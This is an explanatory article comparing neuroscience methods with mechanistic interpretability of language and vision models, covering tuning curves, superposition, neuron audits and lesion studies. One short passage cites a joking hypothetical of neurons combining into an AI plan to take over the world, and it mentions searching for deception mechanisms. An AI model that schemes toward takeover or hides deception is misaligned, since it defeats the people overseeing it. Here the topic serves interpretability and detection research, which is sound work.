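# Neuroscience methods for finding and testing mechanisms in language and vision models, by hand and by automated systems

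## Why a trained network can be studied like a brain

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers chosen by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, and so are most programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their developers design the training and can measure how well the network performs, but they almost never know how it arrives at its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it.

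Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. A brain also consists of many small units that together turn inputs into useful behaviour, and it did not evolve to be easy to understand. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how brain research could make AI safer, reports that leading figures in interpretability have called their field a "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) later applied the biological framing to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

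### Networks, layers and neurons

The neuron of an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes several numbers as inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, the nonlinearity. A common nonlinearity turns every negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums alone. The result is the neuron's activation on that input:

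activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0. Inputs of 2 and 0.4 give a weighted sum of 0.6, which is also the activation. If the second input rises to 3, the sum falls to −2 and the activation is 0. The neuron crudely detects when the first input is large and the second is small.

A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. The weights correspond to the brain's wiring, and the activations to the firing of its neurons.

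Many image networks are convolutional. Each neuron in an early layer receives only a small patch of the picture, and copies of it with identical weights cover the other patches, so a detector for a slanted edge works anywhere in the image. Later layers combine edges into curves, textures and parts of objects. Because the copies share weights, researchers can study one neuron in place of all its copies. Chris Olah (2021), in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, estimates that the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 hold about 1,000 distinct neurons, against some 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex, so a small team can look at every distinct neuron in those layers.

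### The transformer

Language models use a different design, the transformer, which handles text as tokens. These are words or pieces of words. For example, a common scheme cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model starts with a stored list of numbers, called a vector, for each token and passes these vectors through two alternating kinds of layer.

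Attention layers move information between positions in the text. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for how much the second token matters to the first. The head then outputs a sum of the value vectors, weighted by these scores. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "We were sitting on the river bank". When the score between "bank" and "river" is high, the head moves information about the river to the position of "bank", which makes clear what kind of bank is meant. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on one position at a time and contain the neurons defined above.

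Neither kind of layer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that every position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of the transformer around this sum. For one attention layer with heads h₁, h₂ and so on, followed by one MLP layer m, the stream develops like this:

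x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + …

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

The addition in the residual stream matters for almost every experiment on language models because it lets a researcher compute what a single head contributed and subtract exactly that. The subtraction also changes the input to every later layer, so its effect on the output may be larger or smaller than the head's direct contribution. In the two language models that *Talking Heads* (2024) covers, earlier layers place features in small subspaces of the stream, a few dimensions out of hundreds, and later layers read them from there.

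### Mechanistic, causal, autonomous

A mechanistic explanation shows how parts interact to produce a behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for such an explanation of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent the model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. On prompts such as "the men in the park", they found a chain of three features: one marks a plural noun, another marks the plural subject of the main clause, and a third favours plural verb forms such as "are" over singular forms such as "is".

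A claim is causal when an intervention has tested it. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the plural features from the subject noun, and the model continued with a singular verb. The matching singular features had a weaker effect, so they infer that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. They also found that some features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Recording is therefore not enough, because a feature can track grammatical number without the verb depending on it.

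A research system is autonomous when it chooses the next experiment itself. A script that removes each plural feature in turn and prints what happens to the verb is automated but not autonomous, because a person made every choice in it. An AI agent that reads the printout, guesses that one feature matters only in long sentences, and writes new prompts to test the guess is autonomous for that step. Autonomy comes in degrees, since a person may still have chosen the model, the behaviour and the permitted experiments.

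### The two toolkits side by side

Mineault and colleagues match neuroscience laboratory methods with interpretability methods. The table summarizes their comparison, with separate rows for lesions and stimulation.

| Neuroscience method | In a brain | In an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | Vary one property of a stimulus, such as the angle of a bar, and plot a cell's firing | Vary one property of the input and plot a neuron's activation |
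| Preferred stimulus | Search for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most | Search a dataset for the highest activation, or adjust an input step by step to raise it |
| Lesion | Destroy or silence tissue and see what fails | Ablation: set a component's output to zero, to its average or to another stand-in |
| Stimulation | Drive cells with electrodes or with light | Steering: add to an activation, or fix it at a chosen value |
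| Connectomics | Map which cells connect to which | Trace circuits through the weights from layer to layer |
| Decoding | Predict from recorded activity what the subject saw or did | Train a small classifier, a probe, on activations |

Early work on image classifiers went through much of this list in order. In one case that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers suspected that certain neurons detect curves. They computed the images that excite these neurons most, looked at the natural photographs that did the same, and then presented artificial curves of varying angle and bend to plot tuning curves. A visual neuroscientist of the 1960s would have recognised each of these steps. Then, in a step no laboratory can carry out on a piece of cortex, the team wrote a set of weights by hand, based on their theory of how the circuit works. The hand-made circuit reproduced the main findings from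 the trained one.

### Where models are the easier subject

Olah's essay lists such advantages. A researcher can record every neuron in a model on millions of inputs, without measurement noise or synaptic fatigue, and the neurons will be unchanged the next day. The wiring diagram includes the strength and sign of each connection, which a connectome may not. Researchers can also edit the network exactly, and laboratories on different continents can study identical copies of it. Olah mentions unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which he and his collaborators all know as a car detector. In animal work, only the original team has access to the cell it reported on, and it soon loses that access.

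Brain recording has improved a great deal, but it still gives researchers far less access than they have to a trained network. As of 2024, according to Mineault and colleagues, researchers could record nearly all neurons individually only in the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish, and the most they had recorded at once in mice was about a million. Tools for silencing or driving chosen cells were even less precise. Activation patching, in which a researcher replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another, has no practical equivalent in living tissue.

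The same access lets researchers test neuroscience's own methods. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) points out that neuroscientists have little evidence that their standard analyses find what they are meant to find, and proposes checking those analyses on artificial networks.

Complete access to a network is still not enough to explain how it works. Keller and Eisenmann argue this using a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who held that a full account of an information-processing system covers the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. For a language model, engineers know the machinery down to the logic gates, wrote the training objective and can list every matrix multiplication. Yet Keller and Eisenmann observe that the objective, data and architecture together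 fail to predict many of the abilities that appear. Even with billions of exact numbers, researchers lack an account of the procedure in terms a person can follow.

### Where the comparison breaks

Some of the best tools in neuroscience address difficulties that models do not have. Cortical cells are noisy and communicate in spikes, so much of the statistical effort goes into estimating a firing rate from a few unreliable trials, whereas a model's activations can be read directly. Other tools suit systems with recurrent loops, such as brains, which neuroscientists study as dynamical systems that settle into stable states or circle around them. Within a single pass, a transformer runs from the first layer to the last without loops.

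*Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) applies measures from brain recording to language models, but has to allow for having much less data. A language model gives one sample per token for a few hundred tokens, while an electroencephalogram takes 250 to 1,000 samples a second for minutes or hours.

Evolution also helps neuroscientists work out what a brain structure is for, because they can compare related species that share it. Conventional networks have no such inheritance or embryonic development. Brains tend to place similarly tuned cells next to each other, which helps researchers recording from a patch of tissue, whereas the order of neurons in a standard MLP layer is arbitrary.

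Solinsky and Pakhomov go further and call the analogy between artificial and biological neurons invalid. They point out that an artificial neuron outputs one number, while a biological neuron signals in a variety of codes, and they cite work in which simulating a single cell took up to 1,000 artificial neurons. This is a fair warning against taking the word "neuron" literally. It is a weaker objection to the methods, because removing a part to see how behaviour changes doesn't require the part to resemble a cell, and the same approach would work on a car engine.

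It is also a mistake to infer from shared methods, or from similar activity, that brains and models work alike. Researchers can often predict brain responses to language from a language model's activations. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review of this work, concludes that these matches mostly reflect a similar function and do not establish a common mechanism. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that mechanisms found in models can give neuroscientists hypotheses to test even where the brain turns out to work differently. It rightly leaves that testing to experiments on brains.

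Not every neuroscientist wants to study models. In a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah asked the audience for help with language models. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, he argued partly that models are easier to study than brains, so failing to understand models would be a bad sign for understanding the brain. The attendee, a neuroscientist, accepted this but was unmoved, because the colleagues who had stayed in the field mostly wanted to understand animals.

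### Single neurons or populations

Within each field, researchers disagree about the right unit of study. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains behaviour by individual neurons and the connections between them, as one would explain a reflex. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, treats the joint activity of a population of neurons as a point in a high-dimensional space, and explains thinking as movement through that space or as a transformation from one space to another. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a conference debate, traces the rise of the population view to recordings from many cells at once and to the failure of single-cell accounts to explain much of cognition.

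Interpretability has moved in the same direction for a similar reason. Researchers first studied neurons one at a time and soon found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that reacted strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. Biological neurons do this too. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) gives the example of dopamine neurons that encode both how valuable a stimulus is and how much it stands out.

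A single position in a vector need not mean anything. Suppose a layer represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). If we multiply all three vectors by an invertible matrix and change the next layer's weights to undo the multiplication, the network's output stays the same on every input, but each position can now mix the three concepts. This works only if there is no nonlinearity between the multiplication and the weights that undo it. MLP neurons come after a nonlinearity, so they tend somewhat to line up with single concepts, while positions in the residual stream do so much less.

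*Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) classes circuit analysis as Sherringtonian and top-down work on whole representations as Hopfieldian. In practice the two approaches overlap. A feature from a sparse autoencoder is usually a pattern across many neurons, which fits the Hopfieldian view, but researchers then connect these features into circuits, much as Sherrington did with nerve cells.

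## Recording: what makes a single neuron respond

Recording usually starts with one neuron, even if populations turn out to be the better unit of study. An electrophysiologist who has lowered an electrode next to a cell in the visual cortex does not know what will make it fire, so she shows the animal many pictures, ranks them by the cell's response and guesses what the best ones have in common. She then tests the guess by varying that property and keeping the rest of the picture the same. Guessing the right property can take luck. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to lines at a particular angle because one cell did not respond to the spots they were projecting but fired at the edge of the glass slide as they pushed it into the projector.

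### Finding the preferred stimulus

For an image classifier, the researcher runs the network on, say, a million photographs and stores the neuron's activation on each. A convolutional neuron has a copy at every position, so a common score for a picture is the largest activation among the copies. For a language model, each score belongs to one token, and the researcher also keeps the text before it, because attention may have brought in information from earlier words. The examples with the highest scores are called the neuron's top-activating examples.

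The next step is a tuning curve. Suppose the stimulus is something moving in direction θ, and the neuron receives the two inputs cos θ and sin θ. With weights of 1 and 0, a bias of −0.5 and a nonlinearity that turns negative sums into zero, its activation is

a(θ) = max(0, cos θ − 0.5)

The activation is 0.5 at 0°, about 0.37 at 30° and zero from 60° onwards. A bias of −0.9 would narrow the curve to about 26° on either side. Unlike a ranked list, the curve shows how quickly the response falls from its peak. In a language model, the researcher can do the same with a sentence template, changing only whether the noun is singular or plural, or which language the sentence is in.

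Researchers can also synthesise the stimulus that drives the neuron hardest, a technique they call feature visualisation. They look for the input

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

where argmax picks the x that makes the bracket largest, a(x) is the activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search starts from random noise. At every step the computer works out how the bracket would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. No physiologist can calculate such a gradient through a living brain.

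Without the penalty, a neuron with a(x) = w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs, has no best input because its activation rises without limit as the picture gets brighter. If the penalty R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, the gradient of a(x) − λR(x) is w − 2λx, which is zero at x* = w/(2λ). The preferred stimulus is then a picture of the neuron's own weights, and λ affects only its brightness. Neurons in deeper layers have no such formula. Without a penalty, the search tends to find fine-grained noise that activates them strongly but doesn't look like anything, so researchers often penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalty has to be large enough to remove the noise, but not so large that the resulting smooth image reflects the penalty more than the neuron.

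Synthesis works less well on text, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". An optimiser can find a vector that strongly activates a neuron but corresponds to no word, so work on language models relies heavily on dataset examples. Keller and Eisenmann describe a method that condenses these examples into a graph of the token sequences that activate a neuron. It relies on models with an unusual nonlinearity, SoLU, which multiplies each value x by softmax(x), so that strongly active neurons suppress others in the same layer and fewer are active at once. The graphs had high precision and recall for neurons in early layers, but both fell gradually in later layers.

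### Why top-activating examples mislead

The top twenty examples out of a million show what the neuron does on 0.002% of the data. Most of its influence on the output could come from moderate activations on quite different inputs. The same problem arose later with features from sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to God.

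The examples also reflect whatever tends to appear together in the dataset. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* examined how an image classifier tells a frying pan from a wok. The classifier sensibly used the wok's rounder, deeper shape, but it also treated noodles as evidence for "wok". Adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. Sorting photographs by their "wok" score would have turned up woks and given little reason to suspect the noodles. Changing the food but not the pan exposes the error.

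The inputs that activate a neuron can also look unrelated when they share a pattern. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. In his account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he found "pr" words when he decoded the addresses and "pr" again when he translated the Bengali. Someone who couldn't read either would have concluded that the neuron responded to several unrelated things.

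### Two explanations for mixed neurons

Many neurons still seem to respond to unrelated things when examined more closely. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that the image classifier with the lipstick-and-wild-boar neuron has another that fires for clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the equivalent in text, where one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

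The usual explanation is superposition. A layer that gives every feature its own neuron can represent only as many features as it has neurons. It can represent more if each feature is a direction across several neurons and the directions overlap a little. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts, including "dog", "apple" and "heart".

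The trick can be checked with exact angles. Suppose the two activations, which may be negative here, are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the five concepts are directions spaced 72° apart around a circle of radius 1, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart". A later layer can score each concept by the dot product of its direction and the point, which measures how far the point lies in that direction. When only "dog" is present, "dog" scores 1, its two neighbours score 0.31 and the other two score −0.81, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly detects only "dog". When "dog" and "heart" are both present, their directions add up to a point exactly in the direction of "apple". "Apple" then scores 0.62 while "dog" and "heart" score only 0.19 each, so the layer wrongly detects "apple" and misses the two concepts that are present.

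How much these errors matter depends on how often concepts coincide. If each of the five concepts appears independently on half of all inputs, two or more appear together 81% of the time and the scheme is useless. If each appears on 1% of inputs, that happens on about one input in a thousand. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that rare features are good candidates for superposition, but frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, and the concepts each one responds to don't need to have anything in common except that they rarely occur together.

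Cammarata prefers to explain polysemantic neurons by recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. In his example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the first and last stages will call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step was small. Cammarata writes that he helped propose both this explanation and superposition, and that the field bet on superposition, as he did until recently.

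He set out the case in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on 15 October 2026. Much of it is about how people describe neurons. When he is stuck, he asks himself how he would describe the neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he no longer thinks of neurons as detectors of human categories, but as gates that let some of the signal through and block the rest. The same piece gives an invented example of a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin. The neuron seems impossible to interpret until one notices that Italy produces all of them.

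The invented case also shows how easily this kind of reasoning can go wrong, because a determined reader can find something in common among almost any handful of inputs. A shared description is useful only if we can use it to predict which new inputs will excite the neuron and which will not.

Another way to tell the explanations apart is to examine which inputs made the neuron fire each time. *DUNE* (2026) does this by collecting examples that activate a neuron, recording how much each input contributed to each activation, and grouping similar patterns of contributions. It then divides the neuron's incoming weights among several subunits that sum to the original neuron. The method split one unit in the vision model DINOv2 into three subunits. In another test, suppressing the subunits that supported "train" changed the description of an image to a tractor on a gravel path, while the colour,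 orientation and outdoor setting stayed the same. If a neuron has one meaning, its contribution patterns should be hard to separate into unrelated groups.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, the image classifier whose early layers Olah's group studied neuron by neuron. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as responding to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron became a common illustration of superposition because cats and cars seldom appear in the same photograph and seem to have little in common.

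For the 2026 essay, Cammarata returned to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might show, and decided it was a V. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car can have a similar pointed outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

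The pool tables are better evidence than the cats and cars. If training had packed a cat detector and an unrelated car detector into one neuron, we would not expect it to fire at the corner of a pool table. The dobermann is also useful evidence, since a neuron for animal faces should respond to it. Such cases are the strongest evidence when the researcher predicts them before looking. The cat legs in the original description fit less well, although a pair of legs can form a V.

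Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as the feature they share. That is a more modest claim than "it is a V detector". To help choose between the two claims, a researcher could measure a tuning curve by drawing a bare V on a blank background, varying its angle and comparing the peak activation with the activation for a cat's face. If the bare V activates the neuron nearly as strongly, the contour is enough, but if the activation is much weaker, fur, headlights or other details must also contribute.

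Cammarata's essay reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, and that as far as he knows nobody had noticed them. A researcher who sorts images by object name would easily miss these neurons, because the images that activate each one most strongly show objects with different names.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata also checked language models, starting with GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while he was at OpenAI, an automated labeling project there interpreted only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related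 jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Neurons in GPT-2 hardly go below zero, so for them the distinction barely matters. In Qwen3 each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual stream x, after passing the first through a nonlinearity f:

a(x) = f(g·x) × (u·x)

The second sum can be negative, so the neuron can be strongly active in either direction. The neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed set of outgoing weights, to the residual stream, so a negative activation changes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. It therefore makes sense to describe each direction separately.

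Counting each pole separately makes the percentage look better, however. A neuron that is strongly positive on recipes and strongly negative on tax law counts as two poles with one job each, though most people would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

| Share | Model | Unit | What counted as success |
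|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | An automatically written label predicted the activations well |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | Neuron, random sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | One main job, with small related offshoots allowed |

The 1.7% and 90% figures that people have quoted as a before and after differ in the model, the unit and the test, and thezvi rightly warns that there was no like-for-like jump from one to the other. The two GPT-2 XL figures are closer to a fair comparison. The network's weights did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise to 70% must come from better tools and a different criterion, though the totals don't show how much each contributed. The judgement of what counts as one meaning matters far more than chance, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage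 points.

The higher figure for the newer model doesn't settle the argument about superposition either, because it has two possible explanations. Cammarata observes that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. Larger models also have less need to pack features together, since superposition is a response to a shortage of neurons.

### Replies to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The loosest part of the definition is probably that it allows offshoots of the main meaning. "Do it yourself" is clearly an offshoot of "diy", but other cases depend on how generous the judge is.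 Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking the righteous feeling when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That may well be accurate, but a description with so many parts can be made to fit many different examples.

Nanda's other objection would apply even under a stricter definition. He told reporters that it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times article gives a deliberately silly example, in which the neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for each neuron separately would not reveal the plan.

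In Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks*, days of the week and months of the year form loops in activation space, while years in history lie along smooth curves. A single neuron in such a model might respond most to Wednesday and less to Tuesday and Thursday. Its tuning curve would be correct, but we would need to record several neurons together to see that the days form a loop.

Cammarata answers that each neuron a researcher explains narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than hunting for one vague concept such as deception. He expects "deception" to consist of smaller mechanisms that matter for safety and that nobody would think to look for. He calls the last step of his argument, that this approach could be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

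Researchers had already begun to reconsider neurons before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders, so researchers can describe a model's computation compactly without training a second network. This supports Cammarata's advice to work with neurons directly, though a compact circuit can still include neurons with several functions. Most of the field has yet to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from the same month as the essay, still describes the consensus as moving beyond the neuron to an underlying set of sparse features.

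The evidence for the audits is still thin. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He says he found similar results in models of up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but the technical companion paper he promised with the details had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. Until outsiders can apply his criterion to the same neurons and compare their judgments, the 90% figure is best treated as one experienced researcher's estimate. It is still a good reason to doubt that most neurons in large models are arbitrary mixtures.

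### Information the model does not use

Even a perfect description of what makes a neuron respond does not show what effect the response has. Goodfire's essay includes an experiment that tests this effect for a group of neurons. Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 related neurons changes the answer to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" drops to 0.24, whereas it stays at 0.91 when 18 random neurons are removed from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment but notes that the public write-up omits how Goodfire chose the size of the group and how it removed the neurons.

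Yavuz's own work shows that a model can depend on neurons whose recorded activity barely changes with the input. He gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons whose removal hurt its performance. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. Yet the activations of the 12 hardly varied from question to question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, so a researcher looking for neurons that distinguish Paris from Stockholm would have missed them all. Replacing their activations with those from other questions made almost no difference, so Yavuz found no sign that they held anything specific to a question, and concluded that the model depended on the steady signal they supplied.

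A neuron can also carry information that the model never uses, as with the features on plural nouns that Solinsky and Pakhomov found to have no effect on the verb. This is expected because every activation is computed from the input and so tends to reflect many of its properties, relevant or not. For example, a classifier that separates cats from dogs may contain a neuron that responds to the colour of the wall behind them. In the extreme case, a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could have a tuning curve as sharp as any in the network, but removing it would not change the model's output.

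## Lesions and stimulation: silencing or driving chosen units

To learn whether a model uses a neuron, a researcher has to interfere with that neuron and watch the model's output. Neurologists got their earliest evidence about language in much the same way, from patients whose strokes had damaged part of the brain. Unlike those neurologists, a researcher studying a model can choose which units to remove. A mid-sized language model has over a hundred thousand units in the residual stream alone, counting each layer separately, so the researcher first needs a shortlist.

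### Picking the units to remove

Researchers can test what units in a model do with a two-step method from human brain research. The first step is a functional localizer, a test that picks out units that respond more to one class of stimuli than to a matched control class. To find a person's language areas, for example, neuroscientists scan her while she reads sentences and while she reads strings of made-up words, and keep the areas that respond more to the sentences. Both tasks engage vision and attention, so those responses largely cancel out. The second step is to study people with damage to these areas and see what they can no longer do. In a model, researchers instead ablate, or silence, the units that the localizer picked out.

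A common way to rank the units is by a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are a unit's mean responses to the two classes, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 1.2 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. With 240 stimuli in each class, t is 4.4, which is very unlikely to arise by chance. With 10 in each class, t is only 0.9, and plenty of units with no real preference will score higher.

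### What a dissociation shows

In a single dissociation, a lesion impairs one task and spares another. For example, a model might score 90% on both a grammar test and an arithmetic test, then 55% on grammar and 88% on arithmetic after someone removes a group of units, A. This shows that the grammar test is more sensitive to losing A. It doesn't show that A is specialised for grammar, because the grammar test may be more easily disrupted by damage in general.

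A double dissociation adds a second lesion with the opposite result. If removing another group, B, leaves grammar at 89% and cuts arithmetic to 50%, fragility can't explain both results. The two tasks must depend on the two groups to different degrees, but the model need not have separate modules for grammar and arithmetic. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites 1993 work in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged a small network to varying degrees and got double dissociations without separate modules.

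Many studies of models compare the chosen units only with random ones. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), removing neurons selected for verbs changed the part-of-speech tag in 46.3% of cases, against 4.5% for random neurons. For adjectives, the figures were 59.2% and 4.1%. These results show that the selected neurons matter more than most. To show that the verb neurons are specific to verbs, one would also have to count how many noun and adjective tags change when they are removed.

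### The language network

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the full design to language models. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. These came from the materials neuroscientists use with people, who typically see 96 of each. They recorded the output of every transformer block, which is the residual stream at that depth, and ranked the coordinates from all blocks by t-statistic. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, or 131,072 candidates, so the top 1% came to about 1,300 units.

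They then lesioned ten models by setting the top 0.125%, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1% of units to zero, and tested them on three language benchmarks (SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE). As a control, they removed the same number of random units from the rest of the model, and did this three times. Removing the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in Llama-3-8B, lowered performance with a Cohen's d of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

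At 1%, the damage is obvious in the models' output. The intact models all continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B wrote "fool" over and over. When random units were removed instead, four of the five models shown still gave the usual ending, and Gemma-2B wrote "jumped over the lazy lamb".

The language units also behaved somewhat like the human language areas. They responded most to real sentences and less to scrambled words, grammatical "Jabberwocky"-style nonsense, and scrambled nonsense. They also responded more to English than to equations or C++ code. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used only a small share of a model's units to predict brain recordings, the language units gave better predictions than randomly chosen ones.

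The result is strong evidence that a few units matter a great deal for language, but it doesn't show a dissociation between language and other abilities. Damage confined to a person's language areas can leave arithmetic, reasoning and the understanding of other minds largely intact. A language model without its language units can't process the question, so it fails every verbal task, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. The random control is also imperfect because the randomly drawn units aren't matched to the selected ones for size, and zeroing a coordinate that is usually large disturbs the stream more than zeroing one that is usually near zero.

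### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two more localizers from brain research. For the multiple demand network, a set of human brain areas that become more active as any task gets harder, they contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. The photograph and map stories serve as a control because they also require the reader to keep track of a wrong version of the world, but not of what someone believes.

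The localizers for the multiple demand network and theory of mind worked much less well. If a model has a true multiple demand network, silencing the selected units should reduce its performance more on hard mathematics questions than on easy ones. Only three of ten models showed this pattern. Four showed a specific effect for theory of mind.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion parameters, and the effect largely disappeared. Removing the top 1% of units did no more harm than removing random ones on any of six benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the most active. Removing units chosen by the mathematics localizer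 hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units did, which is close to the opposite of a dissociation.

Jamaa and colleagues suggest using broader sets of stimuli, since their arithmetic contrast used only addition and subtraction. The theory-of-mind contrast had ten stories per class, so chance must also strongly affect which units rank highest. More fundamentally, a localizer can find only units whose activity differs between the two conditions. It could therefore miss units like the 12 neurons that Yavuz removed from Qwen3-0.6B, whose activity barely changed from question to question even though the model depended on them.

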